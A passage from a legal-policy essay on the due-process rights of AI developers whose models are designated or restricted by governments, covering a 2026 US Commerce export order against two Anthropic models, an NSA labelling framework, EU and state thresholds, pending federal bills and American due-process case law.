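# Due-process rights of AI developers facing capability designations

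## What a capability designation is and what a fair procedure consists of

A capability designation is an official finding, with legal consequences, that a named AI model or the company that builds it has crossed a threshold of ability or risk. Designation is one way to identify the advanced models that a law treats differently. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) label a model a "covered frontier model" for its cyber capabilities. In the European Union, Article 52 of the AI Act lets the European Commission designate a general-purpose model as presenting systemic risk, roughly a risk of harm on a very large scale. "Due process" is the American term for the fair procedure that government owes people before it takes away their liberty or property. European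 lawyers use the terms "good administration" and "rights of defence" instead.

A finding can have the same effect as a designation without being called one. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a license to export something. In the letter, the department named the two models and treated them as too risky for a whole class of users.

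### What follows from a designation

A developer whose model the Commission designates (a "provider" in the AI Act) has continuing duties to test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The model also goes on a public list.

Other consequences take effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and forced the company to disable both models for every customer, including Americans. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce first weighed what it called "diversion risks", found the safeguards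 adequate, and let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Commerce then lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and general access returned on July 1, nineteen days after the letter.

Delay is a milder harm, and a developer can suffer it without any formal finding. On June 26 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its GPT-5.6 models as a limited preview at the US government's request. Around 20 companies got access, each with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The models then went through more testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, before officials cleared a wide launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released them broadly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work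 tool*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that OpenAI's consent meant little two weeks after the order against Anthropic. That may be right, but a company that agrees to a request will have trouble pointing to a decision it can contest.

### How a test result becomes a finding

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. In a cyber evaluation, testers might collect programs with known security flaws, give the model tools for running code, ask it to find and exploit the flaws, and count its successes. An official then compares the score with a threshold. Counting successes is easy, but most of the other steps require judgment, starting with the choice of tasks. The tasks only stand in for the harm that worries the official, and a model that finds flaws in fifty small programs may still be unable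 to break into a hospital network.

Lawmakers have often preferred to count training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, rather than measure capability. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the two approaches. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and others can verify it. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and it becomes less reliable as engineers learn to build strong models with less of it. Capability is more closely related to the risks the law is meant to address, but nobody can generally measure it until training is over, and good benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are notoriously hard to build. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI referred to "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Two competent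 testers could disagree about whether a model meets that description, but they could soon settle whether its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

Test results can also depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task on one try in ten. If testers allow ten independent tries and count any success, the chance that it solves the task is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With the threshold at half the tasks, the model falls far below the line with one try per task and clears it with ten. Both protocols are reasonable. An attacker with money can afford ten tries, or ten thousand, so a cautious official has good reason to use intensive elicitation, but a developer may fairly answer that ten tries help only an attacker who can tell which one worked.

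Setting the threshold also means choosing what to compare the model with, and the government and Anthropic seem to have disagreed widely on this. By the company's account, officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and saw a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, that other public models could find without a bypass. This is a strong answer if the test is what Fable 5 adds to what anyone can already get.

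The letter gave no reasoning, but there is a good case for the order. Anthropic had added safeguards to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities, and it said openly that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock all of those abilities. The demonstration of an early flaw in the safeguards also supports the opposing reading, but an official could reasonably take it as a warning about the next flaw and judge the danger by what the model can do once the safeguards fail.

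### The five rights and their legal sources

A finding with this much judgment in it can be wrong in ways that the developer is well placed to notice. Fair procedure gives it five means of saying so:

1. Notice: the developer learns what the authority proposes to find, and on what grounds, while an answer can still change the outcome.
2. A hearing, in writing or in person, puts the developer's facts and arguments before the official who decides.
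3. Access to the evidence allows the developer to check the tests themselves, including the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring.
4. Reasons make the official connect the evidence to the conclusion, so that a gap between them shows.
5. Judicial review lets someone outside the agency decide whether it kept to the law.

Some lists of procedural requirements are longer. The one most familiar to American administrative lawyers, from Judge Henry Friendly's 1975 article "Some Kind of Hearing", begins with an unbiased tribunal, according to Ballotpedia's *Procedural due process rights (administrative state)*. That requirement is part of the right to a hearing, since Justia's *Procedural Due Process* explains that where the Constitution requires a hearing, it requires a fair one before an impartial body. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises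 a related worry about the NSA director, who both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. American law does not treat that combination of roles as bias in itself, but it is still a poor way to discover that the standard was mistaken.

In the United States, due-process rights come mainly from the Fifth Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive any person, including a company, of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". A developer that invokes it must therefore show that it stands to lose liberty or property, known as a protected interest. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review their actions. The most protective procedure in the act resembles a trial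 without a jury, but an agency must use it only when another law requires it, typically with the words "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Otherwise, as Open Casebook's *Adjudication* explains, only the minimal requirements in section 555 of the act apply.

American procedure can involve little review. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order against Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The government's best argument for moving that fast is that, if officials were right about the danger, anyone could use the model during the time spent consulting.

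EU law states these rights more directly, and a developer does not first have to prove that it has property at stake. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. It also gives them access to their file, within limits for confidentiality and business secrets, and requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal.

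### General rules and individual decisions

Neither system offers a personal hearing to everyone a new rule will hurt. American lawyers trace this limit to two disputes over property taxes in Denver. Both arose under the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires the states to provide due process, as the Fifth requires of the federal government.

The first, the Supreme Court's *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), concerned the cost of paving a street. The city's board of public works divided the cost among the adjoining lots, and the city clerk published a notice inviting owners to file written objections within thirty days and promising that the council would hear them. Wolfe Londoner and other owners filed eleven objections, including that the assessment was arbitrary and "outrageously large". The council then met in a special session without telling the owners, resolved that nobody had objected to the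 board's division of the cost, and confirmed the charges.

The Supreme Court held the assessment void. It said that letting owners file objections was not enough, and that an owner must be able to support them "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal". Two facts limit the ruling. Colorado law barred the owners from raising these objections in court afterwards, so the council's hearing was the only one they could get. The Court also saw nothing wrong with the city deciding to pave the street without hearing the owners, whose right to a hearing arose when officials fixed what each would pay.

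The Supreme Court decided *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* seven years later, in 1915. State boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, and a company that owned land there complained that it had not been given a hearing first. The company lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice. They are protected instead, he reasoned, by their political power, however remote, over those who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* because it involved a small number of people "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

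A compute threshold is like the 40 percent increase because it applies to every developer whose model exceeds it. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. When a legislature or agency sets such a number, developers have no constitutional right to a hearing first. An American agency would normally have to publish its proposal and answer public comments, though, which can take several months to several years. A finding that one model scored too high on a cyber test is more like the paving charge. It rests on facts about that model, which its developer knows better than anyone, so the developer may have a right to be heard. Even a fixed threshold can produce an individual dispute, such as one over how many operations a training run used.

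Some cases are harder to classify because they fall between the two. The Center for American Progress counts three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a clear lead in frontier models. A rule worded generally might bind only those three, which is hardly Holmes's "more than a few people". FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment* notes that the question of notice and a hearing becomes more urgent when an order reaches only an identifiable class, and that the answer depends on several factors, including whether a court can review the action later. The reasons for the decision probably matter more than the number of companies affected. If an agency picks a threshold for reasons that would hold for any developer, three companies have little more claim to a hearing than three hundred would. But general wording should not excuse the agency from offering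 a hearing if it derived the threshold from one company's test results.

An individual decision can also be mistaken for a general rule. A congressional letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), observed that the June order concerned a single model yet raised questions for the whole American AI industry. The order did raise those questions, but other companies' interest in the precedent does not make a decision about Anthropic's models a general rule.

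### Evidence that is dangerous to show

The hardest conflict is that a developer cannot answer evidence it has not seen, but some evidence is dangerous to disclose or would lose its value if disclosed. Anthropic says that the June letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. The company rebutted a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. If it guessed wrong, its rebuttal did not address the government's evidence. Yet anyone who obtained a written description of a working jailbreak could use it, test questions lose their value once a developer can train on them, and the rest of the file may contain intelligence or a competitor's trade secrets. The developer is often the party best able to spot a faulty test, but it also has the strongest motive to train its next model to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five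 questions the US government should answer* criticizes the government's secrecy but accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. It suggests that officials keep their attack tests secret but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face review. That would help with notice, but it would not help a developer check a test result it thinks is wrong.

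## Finding out which American decision can be contested

Before a developer in the United States can contest a designation, it has to work out what the government has decided, who decided it and under which law. This can be hard because federal officials have held models back through requests as well as orders. The two federal routes in use are the National Security Agency's classified testing and the Commerce Department's export powers. State laws rely on numerical thresholds that developers apply to themselves. Several bills in Congress would create new federal powers.

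### What courts treat as a decision

A company that sues a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act must usually show that it is challenging "final agency action". The Supreme Court set two conditions for this in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The agency must have finished deciding, so a draft or a staff opinion does not count. Its action must also determine someone's rights or obligations, or have some other legal consequence.

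An official finding can meet both conditions without ordering anyone to do anything. In *US Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a company wanted to mine peat in Minnesota, and the Corps found that the land contained waters protected by federal law. If the Corps had found the opposite, the owner would have been safe from government enforcement suits for five years. The Court held that being denied that protection was a sufficient legal consequence, and that the company could challenge the finding without first digging and waiting for the government to sue.

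A company may be unable to contest an agency's request for voluntary action. In *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2003), agency staff told a manufacturer they believed its fire sprinklers were hazardous and asked it to take corrective action voluntarily. The company sued and lost. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that the agency had not yet imposed any obligation, because it would still have to bring a formal case and prove the hazard. The company faced real commercial pressure, but that does not count as a legal consequence.

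A developer that postpones a launch because officials asked it to is in much the same position as the sprinkler company.

### The NSA director's label

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA must consult other officials before labeling a model, including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A classified benchmarking process measures a model's cyber capabilities and sets the threshold for the label. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model.

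Under the order's text in the Federal Register, officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can withhold notice of a score from the company whose model they tested. The order has no procedure for objecting to the result.

Developers take part through a voluntary framework. They can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies for the label, give officials access to a model that does, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. Officials have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, and a public launch may come much later. The order does not limit the director to models whose developers have volunteered, so the NSA could apparently test and label a model already on sale without being asked.

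The framework was due by August 1, 2026. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly completed it in early August but declined to publish it. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant writing for Tech Policy Press that month, counted roughly 100 organizations with early access to models and found no published criteria for joining them. She also noted reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments.

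In October the White House created the Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Developers should ask which statute makes that deadline binding, because the White House cannot create a legal duty just by announcing one.

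The government does not appear to have publicly named any covered frontier model. Because the benchmarking is classified, the lack of a named model is weak evidence that none exists.

Two clauses of the order matter to a developer considering a lawsuit. Section 3(c) rules out reading the frontier-model provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. If an official cited those provisions as authority to block a release, the developer could cite section 3(c) in reply. Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right enforceable against the government. If the NSA kept a model for sixty days, the developer could not sue merely because the order sets a limit of thirty. It could still rely on the Constitution or a statute, including the Administrative Procedure Act.

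The act would probably not help developers much at present. A developer would have to challenge the director's determination rather than the order, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the act. The determination may well be complete, but the order's text attaches no mandatory consequence to it. If another agency attached one to the label, for instance by refusing to buy covered models or by requiring a license to export them, the label would look more like the Corps's finding about the peat land. Developers therefore have good reason to check new procurement and export rules for any mention of the label.

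### When refusing a request is costly

The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice, because a company that stays out risks sudden export controls. Taking part does not remove that risk. According to the firm, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's model even though the company had given the government a preview before release and worked with officials on the dangers.

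A developer could argue that a request backed by such a threat is really an order. The closest Supreme Court authority is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which held that a state regulator may not, even informally, pressure companies into punishing speech she dislikes. To rely on it, a developer would have to show that officials made a real threat and used it to suppress speech. Courts have not settled how far a model's release or its output counts as the developer's own speech, and an official worried about hacking would say the request had nothing to do with speech.

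The more practical step is for the developer to ask officials in writing whether the request is mandatory and, if so, under what law. If they say yes, the developer has something closer to a decision it can contest, and if they say no, it has a record that it was free to release the model. Many companies will hesitate to send that letter to an agency whose goodwill they need, which is a fair criticism of the arrangement.

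### The Commerce Department's letter

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was clearly an order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it, and HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

"Is informed" letters are based on the Export Administration Regulations, the department's rules for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department may send one when there is an unacceptable risk that particular exports will end up in activities such as weapons programs. Officials may inform the company orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. They do not have to publish the notice or hear the company's case first. The department had already sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, but HSF Kramer says export controls first restricted foreign access to frontier AI models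 in June.

The order covered foreign nationals living in America because the regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is doubtful that this reasoning extends to a chatbot, because a person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers while the model stays on the company's servers. The Cato analysis quotes two lawyers, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who had argued that export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" and fit poorly with systems that produce unlimited new outputs for anonymous users. The department's best reply is that the answers can themselves be technology. If a model writes a working attack for someone abroad, technical information has crossed the border, even if nobody had written it down before.

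The evidence of a jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to give information about security flaws in websites, according to the Cato analysis. The analysis cites a security executive's view that such information is worth far more to defenders than to attackers. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, another Cato commentary, notes that there is no report of an expert-led evaluation behind the controls. An official could answer that a department does not need a long study to act on a newly demonstrated flaw.

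#### Why the usual administrative law did not apply

Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review. Even the minimal requirements of section 555 of title 5 do not apply.

Neither federal route therefore works for a developer. The NSA's label falls under the act but probably has no legal consequences. The Commerce letter shut down two products overnight, but the act does not cover it.

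The rationale for the exemption is that export controls are tools of foreign policy, and having to publish a proposal and take comments would give buyers months to stock up before a restriction took effect. This argument is strong for chips. It also has some force for a hosted model, since an attacker who knew that access was about to end could hurry to use the model. It is a weaker justification for withholding reasons from the company once the restriction is in place.

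A developer still has a few ways to object:

- It can claim that the department violated the Constitution, provided it can show a protected interest.
- It can argue that the department acted wholly outside the powers Congress gave it. A Chinese textile company tried this in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), after the department put it on a list of restricted foreign businesses. The federal appeals court in Washington thought the claim unlikely to succeed and refused to suspend the listing.
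- Part 756 of the export regulations offers an internal appeal to the under secretary in charge of export controls, normally within 45 days. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it.

The internal appeal is the cheapest option, but it goes to the head of the bureau that administers the controls. In June the bureau's head was Jeffrey Kessler, who later defended the order before Congress.

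Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the department lifted the controls in under three weeks. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by cooperating than by suing. Cooperating is probably faster, but Londoño says Fable 5 came back with new guardrails that limit what it can do and make it fall back on weaker models more often. And because there was no ruling, the next company to receive such a letter will know no more than Anthropic did about whether the department has this power.

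One customer, a legal technology company called Legion, did sue the government in June, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly hurt its business. Customers like Legion may be more willing to sue than the developer, which has to deal with the same officials over its next model, but they also have less access to the evidence.

### State thresholds and self-assessment

Under state law, by contrast, no official has to single out a developer. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York has amended its RAISE Act to set very similar thresholds, and Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating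 the Frontier* (2026).

The developer decides for itself whether it fits the definition. If the state disagrees, the dispute goes to court. In California, the attorney general can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer then gets the procedure of an ordinary court case, with access to the state's evidence and a judge who has no part in enforcing the law. On procedure alone, this is by far the best of the American routes. However, a company that wrongly decides it falls outside the definition finds out when the state sues it.

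Most arguments would be about how to count training compute. SB 53 includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Neither stage exceeds the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ does. It is less clear how to count compute when a small company lightly fine-tunes a large model that someone else released. If the original developer's compute counts, the small company has made a frontier model with almost no computing of its own. Its low revenue would exempt it from the heavier duties, unless a high-revenue company controls it.

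California may move beyond self-assessment. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes recommendations the state released in November 2026 that call for state-set baseline standards. It also says California's proposals would allow emergency shutdowns. Under such a system, someone would have to find that a particular model was dangerous, and the developer would have the same questions about notice and evidence that Anthropic had in June.

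### Whether the federal process should stay informal

Critics of the federal process come from both left and right, and most accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a model. The left-leaning Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to unchecked discretion. It argues that without published rules, a president could give early access to one political party and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while a favored competitor launched. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any restriction. The administration's separate fight with Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk adds to the center's suspicion, though it does not prove that the export order was retaliation.

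The Cato analysis measures the June letter against principles of the rule of law. The public learned of the order from Anthropic rather than from the government, and no developer could have planned for it. The analysis also argues that the government should treat like cases alike, which would mean sending letters to other companies whose models have advanced cyber capabilities. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because Fable 5 was a restricted version of Mythos, and an official could reasonably think that a flaw in its safeguards exposed more than a flaw in a rival's would. The department could have answered the objection by giving that reason.

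Londoño opposes licensing AI models but thinks the present arrangement may be worse. A licensing agency created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasoning, take criticism from scientists and offer an appeal.

De Mooy makes the most specific proposals. She would set a maximum period for review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a defined legal power and stated its basis. Every review would end in one of five outcomes:

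1. release
2. release with conditions
3. limited deployment
4. a bounded delay while officials gather more evidence
5. restriction under a named legal authority

The developer would get a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard, with narrow redactions for national security. It would also get a specified way to have any restriction lifted and an appeal to a different authority. Besides making the process fairer, these rules would put any restriction in writing under a named power, which is much easier to recognize as final agency action than a conversation about when it might be wise to launch.

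One argument for keeping the process flexible and secret is that models change quickly. An agency could spend a year or two writing detailed criteria through public rulemaking and end up with tests that every new model passes easily. Developers, and anyone who steals a model, can also learn from published criteria what the government cannot detect. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and secure computing facilities that no private company can match, and it could not use them fully in a public process.

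The Congressional Research Service expects that voluntary cooperation could give agencies early access that helps them find vulnerabilities sooner, and give companies closer collaboration on security. A company that cooperates by choice may share information that its lawyers would advise it to withhold from a regulator. It also keeps the legal right to release its model, which it would lose under a licensing law.

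These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret and to let officials and engineers talk freely, but much weaker reasons to hide a result from the company whose model produced it or to set no time limit on a review. The research service also sees a gap in the voluntary approach, since a major developer can decline to take part. The government therefore needs some power in reserve, and the one it has used so far is an export law that requires almost no procedure.

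Officials have most reason to resist De Mooy's proposed default in favor of release, because a deadline protects the public only if the testers can finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns of this problem in OpenAI's blueprint, saying that mandatory testing will be only as effective as the testing agency's capacity allows. With too few staff, the government would clear models because the deadline had passed. Allowing a short extension, with written reasons and a senior official's signature, would address most of that concern without making the review open-ended.

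### The bills in Congress

None of the major federal bills is law yet. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe three serious proposals that share a basic design, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, relied more on transparency and audits. It also included a voluntary federal testing program, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process" in a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The July 22 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed procedural terms, but Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

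| Bill | Who would test models | What officials could do | What a developer would have to work with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but not set binding safety standards | July text: public comment on all regulations, published reasons when officials review the thresholds, 180 days before a change takes effect | U.S. House of Representatives; Hashim and colleagues |
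| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model needs before release | A refusal to challenge | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Set safety standards, block a release and issue emergency halting orders | The sponsors' promise of "due process" | Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs; Hashim and colleagues |
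| Great American AI Act (draft) | Independent auditors, plus voluntary federal testing | Enforce transparency, audit and security-testing duties | A compute threshold, so disputes much like those under state law | Tech Policy Press; Future of Privacy Forum |

The MONITOR Act's licensing system might give developers better procedure than they have now, even though it looks like the heaviest burden. A refused application is plainly a decision. Section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act also normally requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it suspends or revokes the license. An exception applies where public health, interest or safety requires faster action, and officials would surely invoke it for a model they thought dangerous. But they would have to justify the exception, whereas the Commerce Department had nothing comparable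 to justify in June.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford say the SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary the emergency power almost immediately, while most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Unless the procedural protections take effect on the same day as the power, the first developer to receive a halting order could be no better off than Anthropic was.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act also bears on the argument over Fable 5. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One kind of incident involves help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". This wording seems to support Anthropic's defense in June that other public models could find the same flaws. But a separate exclusion for information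 that people can get elsewhere applies only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could not rely on that exclusion by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. Officials would probably say that Congress wanted to stop developers from using each other as an excuse, and a court would have specific wording in both clauses to interpret.

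Anthropic has drafted a bill that would reportedly limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). After June, it is easy to see why the company wants such a limit. It said then that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". A clear threshold would let officials act in a real emergency while preventing them from acting on a rumor.

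In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. The disagreement is largely about who should bear the risk when evidence is worrying but incomplete, as it often will be. Officials might have only one successful jailbreak and an expert's guess about the next. They may have to allow the release if the law requires an imminent catastrophe, but if suspicion is enough, a developer can lose its main product over a flaw that turns out to be trivial. The July FRONTIER text does little to settle this, since it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one, and a developer and an official could read "impending" very differently.

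## Showing a constitutional right to notice and a hearing in the United States

Until Congress passes one of these bills, a developer that wants notice and a hearing from a federal agency will often have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which applies even to export controls. Courts first ask whether the government has taken away the developer's liberty or property. If it has, they decide how much procedure the government owed.

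Many claims fail at the first step, however bad the procedure was. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected one such claim in *General Electric Co. v. Jackson* (2010). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order companies to clean up hazardous waste without first giving them a hearing before a neutral decision-maker. General Electric, which had received at least 68 of these orders, argued that the agency's practices led to more orders and more mistaken ones. The court refused to weigh the error rate because the company had not shown that the mistakes deprived it of anything the Constitution protects. A developer could likewise lose after proving that a secret test gives the wrong result for half the models it is used on, if it could not show that the errors deprived it of something the Constitution protects.

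### Property a developer already has

A legal right can be property even if it is not land or money. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university in Wisconsin declined to renew David Roth's one-year teaching contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he needed "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to the job, and his contract gave him none after the year ended. The entitlement must come from a source such as a statute, a contract or state property law, so even a reasonable hope of receiving a benefit is not enough.

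An existing license usually counts as a property interest protected by due process. Georgia used to suspend the license of any uninsured driver involved in an accident unless the driver posted security for the possible damages. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. In *Governing AI R&D*, a paper on the legal risks of restricting dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) infer that a court might also require a hearing before the government revokes an AI developer's license. American developers do not currently need a license to release a model, so their nearest equivalents are contracts with customers for models already on sale.

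Lost market value does not give a company a right to notice and a hearing. General Electric said that a cleanup order lowers a company's stock price, damages its brand and raises its borrowing costs. Its expert put the average loss in market value at $76.4 million for a company that refused to comply. In *General Electric Co. v. Browner* (2009), the district court thought that figure too high but accepted that such losses were property. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the losses came from investors' reactions, not from a change in the company's legal rights. A developer whose shares fall after an official calls its model dangerous would have the same problem.

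An order that stops a developer from serving its customers is more direct. The June order, for example, kept Anthropic from performing its contracts with foreign customers. The American customers are a harder case, because the department could argue that their loss of access was a side effect of Anthropic having no way to check nationality. Anthropic could answer that shutting everyone out was the only way to comply, and both sides in the General Electric case accepted that the cost of complying with an order is property.

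Anthropic probably has the stronger argument on that point, but the government can also cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea in which the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That is a serious obstacle to any claim against an export control, though less so when the foreign customer lives in the United States.

General Electric lost on compliance costs for a different reason. It could refuse to obey a cleanup order and wait for the EPA to sue, which would give it a full court hearing before it spent anything on the cleanup. The company argued that it had no real choice, because a judge could impose fines of $37,500 a day and damages of up to three times the cleanup cost. The court disagreed because a judge could excuse a company that had sufficient cause to refuse. A developer could do the same with a designation that the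 government enforces only by suing, but it could not safely do so with an export control, because a willful violation is a crime.

### Reputation and stigma-plus

Damage to reputation is not enough by itself to require a hearing. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Edward Davis had no due-process claim after Louisville police sent merchants a flyer headed "Active Shoplifters" with his name and photograph. The Court distinguished *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding sales to a named woman. She had lost both her good name and a right that other residents kept, the combination that gives the "stigma-plus" doctrine its name.

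A company can show the "plus" in two ways. The first is automatic exclusion, where the finding itself takes away a legal right, such as the right to be considered for some category of government contracts. A company can usually prove this by pointing to a statute. The second is broad preclusion, where the stigma is so severe that it largely shuts the company out of its trade. Proving this requires evidence about the company's business, and the standard is very high.

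A dairy company met that standard in the D.C. Circuit's *Old Dominion Dairy Products, Inc. v. Secretary of Defense* (1980). Almost all its business came from contracts to supply milk to American military bases overseas. In March 1979 an auditor reported three billing irregularities, all of which depended on disputed readings of a complicated contract. The same day, a contracting officer in Okinawa concluded that the company lacked integrity, and his office sent the finding to Yokohama, where the company was bidding for a second contract. Officials spoke to the company several times over the next five days without mentioning the charge. The company then lost both contracts despite being the low bidder. The government paid a competitor about $1.4 million more for the Okinawa contract.

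The court rejected the government's argument that a corporation has no liberty to lose, reasoning that although a corporation cannot marry or bring up children, it can make contracts and carry on a business. It also held that the officers violated due process even though they had a reasonable basis for their finding, because the company might have cleared up a misunderstanding if the officers had told it about the charge. A developer can therefore win on procedure even when the evidence against its model looks adequate.

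Few large AI developers could show that a finding about one model had put them out of business, though a small firm that sells a single cyber model to federal agencies might. Stigma may also be hard to show, because an official's statement that a model is unusually good at hacking could attract some customers, whereas a statement that a company lacks integrity plainly harms its reputation. The developer's best comparison is *Reeve Aleutian Airways v. United States* (1993), in which the D.C. Circuit held that the military affected an airline's liberty interest by suspending it from a transport program on safety grounds.

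### DJI and Hesai

The Secretary of Defense must publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Listed companies cannot contract with the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and they lose access to certain grants and loans from the Energy Department. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit decided two challenges to the list within four days of each other. Both companies faced these exclusions and complained that the secretary had given them no notice, but only one won its due-process claim.

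#### DJI: lost customers were not enough

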